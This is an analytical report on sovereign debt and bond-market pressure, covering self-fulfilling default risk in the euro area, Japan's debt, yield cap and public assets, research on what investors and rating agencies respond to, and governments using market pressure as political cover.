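The debt formula from the start of the report shows how fear can change the outcome. Suppose a country owes 100% of GDP and its economy grows by 3% a year in money terms. If it pays 3% interest, it can hold its debt ratio steady without any primary surplus. If it pays 8%, it needs a surplus of 5% of GDP:

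$$p = (r - g)\,d = (0.08 - 0.03) \times 100\% = 5\%$$

Now suppose the government would rather default than run a surplus above 3% of GDP. If investors expect repayment, they lend at 3% and the government repays them. If they expect default, they demand 8% and the government defaults. The same country can reach either outcome, depending on what investors expect. Economists call the second outcome a self-fulfilling crisis.

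Investors' beliefs decide whether a country defaults only when it is in moderate difficulty. If the same country owed 50% of GDP, even an 8% interest rate would require a surplus of only 2.5% of GDP, so it would pay its debts. If its economy were shrinking by 1% a year, a 3% rate would already require a surplus of 4% of GDP, and it would default whatever investors believed. *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* (De Grauwe and Ji, 2013) uses a similar model and suggests that during the euro crisis Germany was safe, Greece was bound to default, and Ireland, Portugal and Spain were in between.

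Because a jump in yields raises the average interest rate on the government's debt only as old bonds mature, the more urgent risk is that nobody buys the new ones. An investor who thinks others won't buy has good reason not to buy either.

### Testing the argument on euro members

De Grauwe and Ji compared ten euro members with 14 rich countries that had their own currencies, including Japan, Britain and the United States. They measured each country's ten-year spread over Germany from 2000 to the third quarter of 2011. Before the 2008 financial crisis, debt had no clear effect on spreads in either group. Afterwards, each extra percentage point in the debt ratio was associated with a spread about 12 basis points wider in the euro members, but only 2.5 basis points wider in the other countries.

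They also looked for changes in spreads that debt, growth, trade balances and competitiveness could not explain. By the third quarter of 2011, these unexplained changes had added about five percentage points to spreads in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. They found nothing similar in the countries with their own currencies. The unexplained changes accounted for most of the rise in Spain's spread since 2008 and about half of it in Ireland and Portugal, but less than 40% in Greece.

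De Grauwe and Ji attribute the unexplained rise to fear, but it would also include any sensible reaction to news that affected all four countries at once. In October 2010 the leaders of France and Germany agreed that private bondholders should share the losses in future rescues. The unexplained rise became statistically clear in the same quarter. Investors who had just learned that they might not be repaid in full had reason to want a higher yield, even if they were not panicking.

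The comparison group also includes Hungary, which needed an IMF-led rescue in October 2008. Hungary had its own currency, but its government and households owed a lot in foreign currencies. Like Britain in 1976, it needed foreign currency, which its central bank could not create.

The ECB provided a more direct test on 6 September 2012, when it promised to buy unlimited amounts of a troubled member's bonds if the country accepted a rescue programme. Draghi said that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium" of self-fulfilling expectations, according to *From panic-driven austerity to symmetric macroeconomic policies in the eurozone*. Spreads fell sharply, although the ECB never bought any bonds under this bond-buying programme.

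In a column for VoxEU, De Grauwe and Ji showed that a country's spread in mid-2012 accounted for 97% of the variation in how far spreads fell by early 2013. Debt ratios rose in every country over the same months, so this is strong evidence against the view that only lower debt could bring yields down. It does not show that the earlier spreads were wrong, because a guarantee removes the most risk from the riskiest bonds and would produce the same pattern even if investors had judged that risk correctly.

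Evidence that trouble spread between members also supports De Grauwe's account. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou studied the two years around Draghi's July 2012 promise to do "whatever it takes" and found that, before it, news from Spain affected how investors saw the default risk of other members, including Italy and France.

In their column, De Grauwe and Ji also found an almost exact correlation between countries' spreads in 2011 and the depth of their budget cuts that year. They conclude that market panic led policymakers to panic. But Greece, Ireland and Portugal had also borrowed from official lenders that demanded cuts, so the correlation doesn't show whether the cuts came from investor pressure or the terms of the rescue loans.

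### Savers at home and low inflation

Japan's experience fits De Grauwe's argument, but a common alternative explanation is that the government owes most of its debt to its own citizens. For years it had privileged access to their savings. Until 2001 it required the postal savings bank, then the world's largest deposit-taker, to fund a state lending programme. Households still hold deposits worth about 189% of GDP, and only 23% own bonds, shares or mutual funds. Their banks can lend this money abroad, but usually have to insure against currency losses, which uses up much of the extra return from lending abroad.

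Takeo Hoshi and Takatoshi Ito asked in 2014 how long this could last. They reasoned that domestic savers could not hold more government debt than their total financial wealth, and projected that Japan would reach this ceiling in the mid-2020s. It did not. Hoshi (2026), in *Comment on “What about Japan?”*, explains that the government's primary deficits were about as large as official projections had assumed, but interest rates fell below the lowest level he and Ito had considered. Domestic savings helped Japan keep borrowing, but the forecast would probably have been closer if interest rates had not also fallen so far.

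Domestic ownership does not prevent a run either. The British pension funds that sold gilts in 2022 and most of the Greek depositors who emptied their accounts in 2015 were domestic. Japanese savers were less likely to run partly because they had little reason to.

Low inflation is one reason why. *What about Japan?* (Chien, Cole and Lustig, 2026) puts average inflation at only 0.36% a year from 1997 to 2023. Japanese government bonds therefore earned 1.3% a year after inflation despite their tiny yields, and bondholders did reasonably well at the taxpayer's expense. The economy hardly grew in real terms, so Japan did not avoid a crisis through growth outpacing interest, as some countries with large debts can.

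Low inflation also gave the Bank of Japan more freedom than the Bank of England had in 2022. The Bank of Japan was trying to raise inflation, and it could create money to buy bonds for years without breaking its promise to keep prices stable.

### The yield cap

The Bank of Japan began large-scale purchases of government bonds in 2001 and expanded them greatly after 2012. In 2016 it set a target of about zero for the ten-year yield and was ready to buy as many bonds as necessary to meet it. A fund that expected the government to get into trouble could still sell ten-year bonds, but it could not push their price below what the Bank was willing to pay.

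By the end of 2023 the Bank of Japan owned more than half of the government's longer-term bonds. It had begun to loosen its cap on bond yields in December 2022 as inflation rose, and abolished the cap in March 2024. It has since been reducing its monthly bond purchases from about 6 trillion yen towards a goal of 2 trillion.

These purchases also changed what the state owes. When the Bank of Japan buys a ten-year bond from a commercial bank, it pays by adding to that bank's reserves, which are deposits at the central bank. The finance ministry then pays the bond's fixed interest to the central bank, and the public sector as a whole owes the commercial bank the reserves instead, at an interest rate the Bank of Japan can change at any policy meeting.

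At the end of 2023, reserves at the Bank of Japan were equal to 91% of GDP. If the Bank pays interest on nearly all of them, raising its rate by one percentage point immediately costs the public sector about 0.9% of GDP a year. If the public sector owed long-term bonds instead of reserves, most of that cost would arrive only as the bonds matured. The Bank's bond purchases held down borrowing costs for a decade but left Japan much more exposed when rates rose.

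### A state with large investments

The Japanese state also has large assets. Chien and colleagues combined the accounts of central and local government, the Bank of Japan, public pension funds and state lenders, leaving out what these bodies owe one another.

| Share of GDP at year end | 1997 | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total liabilities | 160% | 249% | 276% |
| Bonds and Treasury bills held by others | 42% | 162% | 108% |
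| Bank reserves | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Total assets | 135% | 130% | 181% |
| Shares and foreign securities | 18% | 51% | 95% |
| Net debt | 25% | 118% | 94% |

Net debt fell after 2012 even though the government kept running deficits. A version of the debt formula that includes assets shows how:

$$\Delta n = (r - g)\,n - p - (q - r)\,a$$

Here *n* is net debt, *a* is public assets and *q* is the return on them. If assets are worth 150% of GDP and earn two percentage points more than the state pays on its debt, the extra return covers a primary deficit of 3% of GDP. From 2013 to 2023 the Japanese public sector earned about 5% a year on its assets and paid 0.4% on its liabilities. Chien and colleagues calculate that it gained 6.25% of GDP a year as a result.

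They then estimate how much of this depended on the Bank of Japan. If bonds had returned two percentage points more after 2012 and the Bank had not bought them with reserves, the gain would have been 2.75% of GDP. If the state had also insured its foreign investments against currency movements, it would have lost 0.38% a year. By simple addition, net debt would then have been roughly 70 percentage points of GDP higher by the end of 2023. The first scenario assumes that nothing else would have changed, but higher yields would probably have affected growth, the yen and share prices. Still, the estimates suggest that cheap money and currency risk mattered about equally.

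Makoto Saito, another economist, objects that a government should not count on such gains. If someone borrows at 1% to buy shares expected to earn 5%, the extra four percentage points compensate for the risk of a loss. That loss may also come in a recession, when tax revenue falls. Hoshi accepts this as a warning about the future but thinks past gains still explain how Japan got here. He adds that some of those gains will not reduce future deficits, because good returns at the public pension fund mean that limits on pension increases end sooner.

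Investment gains and the yield cap cannot explain why Japan had no crisis from 1998 to 2012, when its net debt rose almost fivefold. In those years the state earned less on its investments than it paid on its debt, by about 0.6% of GDP a year. The yield cap did not exist yet, and in 2012 the Bank of Japan still held bonds and bills worth only 23% of GDP. Domestic savings, low inflation and the knowledge that the Bank could always buy bonds probably explain the calm, but nobody has managed to measure their effects separately.

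Japan's public sector also held foreign securities worth 57% of GDP in 2023, so the country was in little danger of running short of dollars as Britain had in 1976.

### Higher yields and a weak yen

Inflation has since returned, and the Bank of Japan no longer caps bond yields, so Japanese politicians are more exposed to the bond market. In January 2026 investors sold long-dated bonds after politicians promised tax cuts. In February the government of Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, set aside the old aim of balancing the budget before interest payments. It promised instead to keep debt from growing faster than the economy.

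That rule becomes stricter as yields rise. With debt at 226% of GDP and nominal growth of 3%, it allows a total deficit of about 6.8% of GDP. If the government eventually refinanced all its debt at 2.77%, roughly today's ten-year yield, interest alone would take up 6.3% of GDP.

In early July the ten-year yield touched 2.81%, its highest since October 1996. Investors read the government's new economic blueprint as an attempt to discourage the Bank of Japan from raising interest rates, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Rate Briefly Hits 2.81%, Highest in 30 Years*. The government then changed the blueprint's wording on monetary policy several times as yields rose, as Kihara (2026) reports in *Japan bond jitters overshadow Takaichi's first economic policy roadmap*. This small retreat concerned the central bank rather than the budget. Investors who expect a central bank to tolerate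 more inflation want a higher yield on long bonds, even if they are sure the state will repay its debt.

The government kept its tax plans for longer. In September it approved an outline of food-tax relief and payments to households without deciding how to fund them (News On Japan, *Tax Cut Plan Leaves Funding Gap As BOJ Decision Nears*). In early October the thirty-year yield reached a record, and Takaichi told investors to "rest assured" (Ruberry, *Takaichi tells Japanese investors to ‘rest assured’ amid fiscal worries*, 2026). The ten-year yield was 2.9% on 19 October, when investors were weighing a pledge about how much debt the government would issue (EconoTimes, *Japan’s Government Bond Yields Ease After U.S. Tech Selloff*, 2026).

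On 3 December Japan's ten-year yield was 2.77%, about 82 basis points higher than a year earlier, according to *Japan-Anleihen* (2026), a German market note. American ten-year yields had risen by about as much since late January, so Takaichi's budget can explain only part of the increase. Japan still borrowed at a lower rate than Germany, even though Japan's debt is far larger.

The yen looks weaker than Japan's bonds. A dollar cost about 80 yen in 2012. It briefly cost more than 160 on 12 November 2026 and was near 159 ten days later, according to another instalment of *Japan-Anleihen*, which also puts October's inflation at 2.3%. That is only slightly above the Bank of Japan's 2% target, but a measure of services inflation reached 4.2%, its highest since March 1990 (NTV's *Enflasyon 36 yılın rekorunu kırdı, faiz mesajı geldi* (2026)). Naoki Tamura, who sits on the Bank's policy board, wants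 to raise its interest rate from 1.25% to about 2%.

### What sovereignty leaves in place

The Bank of Japan could cap yields again at any time, and investors could not force the government to miss a payment in yen. The self-fulfilling default that De Grauwe describes is therefore very unlikely in Japan. This is an advantage over euro members, because the government has time to change its budget gradually and the central bank can stop a panic before it causes lasting damage.

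But a new cap would have a drawback that the old one did not have in 2016. The Bank would pay for the bonds by creating reserves. If it kept the interest rate on those reserves low, savers and investment funds would have more reason to buy dollars, and the yen would probably fall further. Imports would then cost more, with inflation already above target. If the Bank raised the rate to protect the yen, the public sector would immediately pay more interest on reserves worth most of a year's GDP. Chien and colleagues warn that rising rates would quickly reduce the government's room to borrow.

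A government that borrows in its own currency is therefore constrained mostly by inflation and the exchange rate. For two decades this constraint barely affected Japan, because prices were hardly rising. Even then, savers bore some of the cost. Chien and colleagues estimate that the public sector's borrowing rate was at least two percentage points a year too low for the risks it was taking, and that the losers were mostly younger households with their money in bank deposits.

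Such losses build up slowly, and savers may never connect them with government borrowing. Voters notice food prices much sooner. If Takaichi borrows to pay for her food-tax relief and the Bank of Japan holds yields down, the yen could weaken and push up food prices, offsetting part of the relief.

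## Which policies bond investors react to

Bond investors evidently look at more than the size of a government's debt. Japan's public debt passed 200% of GDP without a crisis, while Britain's 2022 tax cuts set off a sell-off although they cost only about 2% of GDP a year. The American political scientist Layna Mosley gave the best-known account of what investors look at in her article "Room to Move" (2000) and a book three years later. She concluded that market pressure on rich democracies is strong but narrow. Investors demand higher yields when a few headline indicators get worse, chiefly inflation, the budget deficit and public debt. They largely ignore how a government raises its money and what it spends it on.

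### Asking fund managers

As a graduate student, Mosley had read that financial markets disliked left-wing governments and made it very hard for them to carry out their policies. In *Reflections*, Mosley (2019) describes how she tried to find out whether investors actually held such views. In 1997 she posted letters to institutional investors found through professional directories and financial journalists. She spent six months meeting those who agreed to talk, mostly in London and Frankfurt, and took notes but made no recordings. In autumn 1998, soon after the Asian financial crisis, she did a second round of interviews and learned more about how investors judge poorer countries.

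She also ran regressions on interest rates, comparing countries with one another and over time, and the results were consistent with the interviews. This check matters because a fund manager might claim to be neutral about politics while charging left-wing governments higher interest.

Mosley now says she should have reported more about who declined to meet her and what was happening in politics at the time of each interview. The timing could have affected her results because in early 1997 European governments were trying to qualify for the euro, and the entry tests included limits on inflation, deficits and debt. Investors had an unusually good reason to watch those figures that year, so they may have focused on them more narrowly than they normally do.

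### What information is worth

Mosley attributes this narrow attention to the cost of information. Fund managers hold bonds from many countries and have to decide quickly, so they study a country's policies closely only if doing so is likely to save them money.

Suppose a fund holds €50 million of a country's bonds and would lose half of that in a default. If studying the country's pension laws cuts the fund's chance of being caught in a default by 0.01 percentage points, the study is worth €2,500. If it cuts that chance by 1 percentage point, the study is worth €250,000. The fund would pay an analyst to do the study in the second case but probably not in the first.

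This is roughly why Mosley finds that investors consider more factors in poorer countries. Investors usually assume that a rich country will repay, so they worry mostly about inflation and the exchange rate. Poorer countries are more likely to default, so investors have reason to examine their politics and institutions too. Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019), in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, add that policies vary more among developing countries and that reliable information about them is harder to find.

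Mosley later tested the narrower half of her argument with two other political scientists in *Moving markets?* (Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels, 2020). They examined the 47 most significant reforms of corporate taxes and labour rules in 37 countries from 2004 to 2012, and found little sign in daily data that bond markets reacted systematically. They had expected this because finance professionals' standard economic model makes few clear predictions about such reforms. A cut in corporation tax, for example, might encourage investment but also reduce revenue. The result is good evidence against the idea that bond investors generally push for lower business taxes or weaker job protection. However, reactions to particular reforms could have cancelled out in the average, and investors may have adjusted prices before a reform became law.

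Investors also use shortcuts that have little to do with a government's own figures. *Categories, Creditworthiness, and Contagion*, an earlier study by Brooks, Cunha and Mosley, found that a country's borrowing costs depend partly on how investors see other countries in the same region or rating class, or at the same level of market development. Nones (2025) finds a similar effect from acronyms. Once commentators had grouped Portugal, Ireland, Italy, Greece and Spain as the "PIIGS", bad news about some of them could damage the reputation of the rest. A government with sound headline indicators can therefore face higher borrowing costs because of a neighbour's problems.

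Investors who buy poorer countries' bonds also care about who has already lent to the government. In *Sovereign Risk, Creditor Heterogeneity and Chinese Capital*, Liu and Mosley (2025) found that between 2007 and 2022, news of a Chinese loan raised borrowing costs, especially if the loan was meant to support the budget or supply cash. Investors seem to treat such a loan as a warning sign about the borrower.

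### Elections and left-wing governments

Brooks and her colleagues examined 117 elections in 47 developing countries between 1995 and 2016. They measured each country's spread over US Treasuries and removed the part of its daily movement that common factors could explain. They compared the 90 days before each election with 5,000 randomly chosen periods without one. They counted the market's reaction as significant if the typical daily change before an election fell outside the range that covered 90% of those randomly chosen periods.

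| Outcome | Elections | Share with a significant reaction |
|---|---|---|
| All elections | 117 | 27% |
| New chief executive | 75 | 35% |
| Same chief executive | 42 | 14% |
| Left-wing winner | 36 | 28% |
| Right-wing or centrist winner | 30 | 47% |
| Switch from right to left | 12 | 50% |
| Switch from left to right | 7 | 43% |

The test is designed so that about 10% of ordinary periods would also count as significant, so elections that kept the same leader barely differed from normal times. The figures show no special reaction to left-wing winners, but the groups are small, and the test counts unusual falls in spreads as well as rises. It also stops on election day, before investors have seen what a new government does.

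*Sovereign Risk and Government Change* (Brooks, Cunha and Mosley, 2022) used monthly data from 74 developing countries between 1994 and 2015. It found that left-wing governments did not pay systematically more to borrow, but their spreads varied more, especially just after they took office. This volatility faded as investors learned what the government would do.

Investors can be nervous about an election even when they know who will win, as they were in Mexico in 2018. The left-wing candidate Andrés Manuel López Obrador led throughout the campaign and won by 53% to 22%. Mexico's spread still generally rose between late January and the vote in July, and it became more volatile. López Obrador had softened his rhetoric as he approached power, and investors disagreed about whether he meant it. Even if volatility leaves the average yield unchanged, it can hurt a government that has to refinance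 a lot of debt when yields are temporarily high.

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether left-wing governments pay more to borrow. *Speak Clearly and Carry a Big Stock of Dollar Reserves* examines presidential elections in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela from 1994 to 2007 and finds no real link between partisanship and perceived credit risk, although investors appeared to panic about the left in Brazil in 2002. But *Sovereign Spreads and the Political Leaning of Nations*, which covers 56 countries over 45 years, finds that countries that elect the left more often have higher and more volatile spreads.

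These findings are compatible because the last one compares countries, whereas Brooks and colleagues study what happens when a country's government changes. The larger study explains its result with a model in which leaders of both left and right become reluctant to cut public spending because voters reward it. Investors would then charge more to lend to such a country, even under a conservative government. The correlation could also have another cause, such as poverty that both increases support for the left and makes default more likely.

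### What rating agencies examine

Rating agencies grade governments on how likely they are to repay. Three companies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. Many regulations and funds' own rules use these grades to limit which bonds investors may hold, so a downgrade can make investors sell even if they disagree with it.

Moody's has called itself "agnostic" about whether governments balance their budgets by raising taxes or cutting spending. In *The politics of creditworthiness*, Barta and Makszin (2021) examined 635 S&P reports on 40 European countries from 1999 to 2012. S&P discussed policy about equally often for rich and poorer countries, but paid less attention to politics in the rich ones until the global financial crisis. Policy and politics made up more than a third of the reports' substantive content, according to *The strings of the 'golden straightjacket'*,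 a summary of this research from Cambridge University Press. S&P commented on welfare reform and privatisation, and warned how future choices could affect the rating.

Barta and Makszin present this as evidence against Mosley's claim that rich countries have room to move. It shows that S&P paid attention to more than the totals. But counting words cannot show how much a welfare reform changed a rating, or whether S&P mentioned the reform only because it affected the deficit.

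In *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, Barta and Johnston (2019) test this more directly, using the ratings of 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014. They argue that rating agencies have a business reason to dislike entitlements, such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Investors want stable ratings because a change can force them to trade. But an agency that waits too long to react to bad news may have to cut a rating by several grades at once, which damages its reputation. It can reduce this risk by giving a lower rating from the start to countries whose spending would be hard to cut in a recession. Entitlements are especially hard to cut, and spending on unemployment benefits rises just as tax revenue falls.

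Their results fit this explanation. Countries that spent more on entitlements had lower ratings, while spending on public employees or services such as education had no consistent effect across the rating agencies. But entitlement spending had no link with spreads once Barta and Johnston controlled for ratings. Investors therefore seem about as indifferent to what governments spend on as Mosley claimed, but ratings can still make a generous pension system more expensive to finance.

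Rating agencies may also treat left-wing and right-wing parties differently. *Arbiters or Meddlers?* (Johnston and Barta, 2017) finds that S&P gave left-wing governments lower ratings even after controlling for economic and fiscal conditions. In developing countries, Vaaler, Schrage and Block (2018) found that downgrades became more likely when a right-wing president looked vulnerable to a left-wing challenger. Ratings can matter a great deal in these countries. An IMF study summarised in Central Banking's *IMF paper on emerging bond markets* found that spreads responded to rating changes and global interest rates rather than to domestic data and policy announcements.

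Downgrades can also lower public approval of a government. Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Economic Information and Executive Approval*, used surveys that happened to be under way in 33 countries when a rating changed. Approval of leaders fell after downgrades and rose after upgrades, with stronger effects among people who knew less about the economy. Voters, like fund managers, apparently rely on ratings instead of studying the budget. A downgrade could therefore put pressure on a government even if yields did not move.

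### When investors began to punish debt

Investors have not watched even the headline indicators consistently. De Grauwe and Ji found that euro members' debt began to affect their spreads only after the 2008 financial crisis.

In *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, Barta, Baccaro and Johnston argue that investors' reactions depend on which risk worries them most. They studied 23 rich countries from 1980 to 2017, repeating their analysis over successive periods to see when the pattern changed. Until the late 2000s, investors worried mainly about inflation, and they trusted the euro to keep it low. Once they worried more about default, euro membership became a disadvantage because it left governments with fewer ways to respond to a slump. So Greece or Italy could lose investors' confidence partly because investors' main worry had changed.

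High debt can also drive buyers away. In *Differential Treatment in the Bond Market*, Converse and Mallucci matched default risk in 27 countries with the monthly holdings of individual bond funds. The funds reduced their holdings of a country's bonds when it became riskier, and cut them most sharply if it had high debt. Higher yields did not fully compensate the funds for the extra risk.

Yields can move after an announcement even when investors have not lost confidence. Funcas' *Prolonged Volatility and Bond Markets* (2025) links the large swings in European yields in spring 2025 to Germany's decision to borrow more for investment. Investors who expect faster growth may want a higher yield even if they are sure of repayment. Third Way, an American think tank, argues that economic news and Federal Reserve policy cause most daily movements in Treasury yields, while fiscal policy usually affects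 yields over weeks or months by changing what investors expect. Investors reacted much faster to the British tax cuts of 2022, which came without an official forecast. In Japan in July 2026, they reacted to wording about monetary policy rather than to a budget.

### A limit on the total and a choice of who pays

If investors care mainly about totals, a government can lose control of the size of its deficit and still decide who pays to reduce it. Suppose a country of 50 million people has a GDP of €2 trillion and has to improve its budget by 1% of GDP, or €20 billion. It could collect €400 from every person, collect €40,000 from each of the richest 500,000, or cut pensions by €20 billion. All three measures improve the budget equally if they work as planned, though investors may doubt that the richest people will stay and pay.

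Bond investors leave governments some freedom to choose how they reduce deficits. In 1993, Bill Clinton raised taxes on high earners to reduce the deficit, and long-term yields still fell. The creditors who dictated specific measures were mostly official ones, such as the ECB in its 2011 letter to Italy and Greece's lenders in 2015.

However, a limit on the total deficit can determine which programmes are cut if taxes are politically hard to raise. Consider a government that collects 40% of GDP in revenue and can't get a tax rise through parliament. If investors will finance a deficit of at most 3% of GDP, it can spend 43%. When its interest bill rises from 2% to 3% of GDP, other spending has to fall from 41% to 40%. If parliament also protects pensions and health care, which cost 25%, the remaining programmes, including schools and local services, fall from 16% to 15%, a cut of about 6%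 that no investor asked for.

Mosley's defenders can reply that parliament chose the cuts. Investors would have accepted a tax rise instead, and a different majority could pass one, as Clinton's narrowly did. They are right that parliament could change the outcome, which gives opponents of the cuts a reason to lobby it instead of blaming bondholders. But their argument is weaker when a government has only days to act, because designing and passing a new tax usually takes longer than freezing spending or withdrawing a measure that has not yet taken effect.

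## When governments use market pressure as a justification

When a government drops a policy after a bond sell-off, ministers often say that investors left them no choice. They might say the same if they had wanted to drop it anyway. Cover means using market pressure to justify a policy the government already wanted.

Suppose a government announces a deficit of 3% of GDP, bond prices fall, and a week later it settles for 2%. This could have happened in three ways:

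1. The whole cabinet wanted 3% and would have kept to it in a calm week. The pressure changed the decision.
2. Ten ministers wanted 3% and eight wanted 2%, and the sell-off persuaded two of the ten to switch. The pressure strengthened one side of an existing argument, and that side could use it as cover.
3. The prime minister had wanted 2% all along and was waiting for a good moment to announce it. The pressure supplied only the public reason.

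Outsiders would see the same sell-off and the same retreat each time. To tell these situations apart, they need to know what the government would have done without the sell-off.

### A constraint that Italian officials wanted

Italians use the term *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint, for outside pressure that people inside the government welcome. One of its best-known advocates was Guido Carli, a former governor of the Bank of Italy who signed the Maastricht Treaty as treasury minister in 1992. The treaty made limits on deficits and debt a condition of joining the euro. A minister who could not persuade parliament to cut spending for its own sake could now argue that Italy would be left out of the euro without the cuts.

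In *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, Dyson and Featherstone (1996) argue that a small group of technocrats largely drove Italian policy in the treaty negotiations, with limited involvement from ministers. These officials wanted to keep Italy at the centre of European integration and to reduce Germany's dominance over monetary policy. They also believed that Italy needed economic discipline imposed from outside.

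Scholars disagree about whose interests this served. According to Amyot, in *Making Italian macroeconomic policy*, Dyson and Featherstone give business little role and stress officials who wanted to get around a deadlocked political system. *Stabilization through integration* (2019) instead connects the constraint to conflict with workers, arguing that European pressure decisively helped Italian supporters of deflation in the early 1960s and late 1970s, when employers faced labour unrest. In both accounts, outside pressure pushed Italy in much the same direction that some Italians wanted to go.

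A constraint that one government uses as political cover can later bind its successors. In 1992, Italian officials chose to give up some of the country's freedom, including the ability to have a national central bank buy its bonds. The governments of 2011 and 2018 then faced investors without that protection, whether or not they shared those officials' aims.

### Asking the IMF for conditions

The usual explanation for an IMF programme is that the government needs a loan. In *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?*, the political scientist James Vreeland looked for exceptions in 7,011 yearly observations of 199 countries from 1952 to 2000. Of all the participating governments, Uruguay's in 1990 had the least need for a loan.

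Vreeland argues that some governments want the conditions attached to IMF loans. A president can usually sign an IMF agreement without a vote in parliament, but needs parliament to pass the budget cuts it requires. Suppose legislators think the cuts would do 3 units of harm and keeping the current budget would do none. They will reject the cuts. But if the president has already signed an agreement, and breaking it would do 5 units of harm, they will accept the cuts.

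Uruguay didn't need the IMF's money, so losing it would have been a weak threat. The harm would have had to come from somewhere else, such as investors who took a broken agreement as a bad sign. So the president's plan may have relied on a market reaction that had not happened yet.

A government can also want both the money and the conditions. Vreeland concludes that Tanzania wanted a loan with only weak conditions in 1976, but both a loan and conditions in 1986. Britain in 1976 resembled Tanzania in 1986 in that it was short of dollars and its Treasury already wanted cuts. Uruguay shows that a government may seek conditions without needing a loan, but Vreeland chose it as an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

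The euro-area rescues offer more recent examples. Moury, Ladi and colleagues (2021), in *Capitalising on Constraint*, found that governments in the five bailed-out countries kept some freedom to choose policies and could sometimes use the lenders' conditions to their own advantage. Alonso (2013), in *The Eurozone is not suffering from an economic crisis*, argued that national politicians in both creditor and debtor countries had more influence over European decisions than they admitted to voters.

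### Do voters accept the excuse?

Blaming outsiders helps a leader only if it makes the policy easier to pass or less damaging at the next election. Research from before the euro crisis, which was a much harsher test, gave some reason to think it could. It found that voters in countries more open to trade and foreign capital put less weight on the economy when they judged their government, apparently because they held it less responsible.

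*Democracy without Choice* (Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso, 2017) used surveys of about 152,000 people to study how satisfied they were with democracy in their own country. The table shows average estimates for countries where the EU, the ECB or the IMF intervened and for other euro members.

| Satisfied with democracy | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with interventions | 60% | 53% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
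| Other euro members | 73% | 71% | 71% | 69% | 71% |

Between 2009 and 2013 satisfaction fell by 28 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second. Some of this gap reflects the deeper recession in the first group. After controlling for deficits, earlier satisfaction and each country's trend, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso still found that interventions lowered satisfaction by 19 points in 2010 (when only Greece had signed an agreement), 14 in 2011 and 10 in 2012. They found no effect when they repeated the test as if the interventions had begun in 2009, during the recession but before any rescue.

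Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso conclude that people assumed their governments were free to choose economic policy until they saw outsiders dictate it. They point out that satisfaction rose in Germany while its own government was carrying out painful labour reforms in the 2000s. The comparison is not very persuasive, because Germany did not suffer a slump like Greece's. They also date the ECB's intervention in Italy to May 2011, three months before it began buying Italian bonds, so their 2011 estimate may count some Italians as having seen an intervention that had not yet happened. They studied interventions by official lenders, so their results provide little evidence about pressure from bond investors alone.

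Devine (2019) tested Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso's explanation in *Perceived Government Autonomy, Economic Evaluations, and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, using individual responses to European surveys from 2009 and 2014. The surveys asked people how responsible their government and the EU each were for the economy. If Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso were right, people who held the EU more responsible should have been less satisfied with their own democracy, but in Greece, Portugal, Italy and Cyprus they were more satisfied. Dissatisfaction was instead associated with a poor view of the economy.

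Devine's result suggests that blaming outsiders may protect a country's own politicians. But people who already like their government may look for someone else to blame, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment can avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who hears about the constraint.

In *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions*, Kosmidis reports a telephone survey experiment with about 1,100 Greeks in June 2014, when the end of the second rescue programme was in sight. One group heard that the government would soon have full control of economic policy, another heard that it would still have little room to act, and a control group heard neither. People told to expect full control held the government more responsible for the economy, but their economic expectations affected their vote about as strongly as in the other groups. In the full sample, people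 who were very optimistic about the economy were 47 percentage points more likely to support the governing parties than those who were very pessimistic.

People who heard that the government would have full control were also slightly more likely to support it, so claiming to have no control may even lose a government votes. However, the experiment could not fully test the effect of such a claim, because hearing about the constraint barely changed people's views of who was responsible. Presumably this was because Greeks had already lived under the constraint for four years.

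Voters may respond better to a leader who has visibly resisted. *Daring to Fail* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,018 Greeks two weeks before the election of September 2015. One group heard that Tsipras had not improved Greece's position with its lenders, another that he seemed to have done everything he could, and a third that he had done everything he could without success. Only the combined message increased support for Syriza, and it persuaded about 7% of those who heard it. The effect was mainly among people who thought Greeks had suffered more than other nations. There was much weaker evidence that the message made people blame the creditors instead of Tsipras.

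If this result holds elsewhere, even a leader who wants the outside conditions has a reason to resist them at first. A public quarrel with creditors would then be poor evidence that they forced the policy on an unwilling government.

Most leaders who accepted outside terms did badly at the polls. In the Greek election of May 2012, the two main parties that supported the rescue won only 19% and a little over 13% of the vote (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). *The costs of responsibility for the political establishment of the Eurozone (1999–2015)* (Alonso and Ruiz-Rufino, 2020) compared 54 elections in 12 countries and found that established left-wing parties lost much more support over externally imposed austerity than established right-wing ones. Left-wing leaders therefore have less to gain from using outside pressure as a justification, although they may also have lost votes because austerity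 was further from what they had promised.

### Telling force from cover

Papers written before a crisis are the best evidence of what officials and ministers already wanted, because they cannot be excuses made afterwards. British papers show that Treasury officials wanted cuts two years before the 1976 crisis, while the cabinet minutes show that many ministers did not. The crisis strengthened the officials and the chancellor against the rest of the cabinet. The French advisers' papers show a similar division from 1981. In Italy in 2018, Tria had openly recommended a deficit of 1.6% before the quarrel with Brussels, so he at least already wanted a lower target. No comparable papers are available yet for Truss, Trump or Tsipras. Britain normally keeps cabinet papers closed for 20 years, so historians will have to rely on memoirs and interviews for some time.

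Even good papers can be ambiguous. An official may recommend cuts because they expect investors to demand them later, as Douglas Wass did at the Treasury in 1974.

A government that wants an excuse may also go further than the pressure requires. In April 2025, Trump instead kept a 10% tariff and raised the rate on China, which suggests that he gave up as little as he thought he could. Italy's coalition also conceded less in 2018 than Tria had first wanted. Britain's 1976 cuts look excessive in hindsight, but ministers were relying on forecasts that proved too gloomy. Truss had already abandoned her corporation tax cut when Jeremy Hunt took over as the main decision-maker and reversed other measures too, but nobody knows how much less would have satisfied investors.

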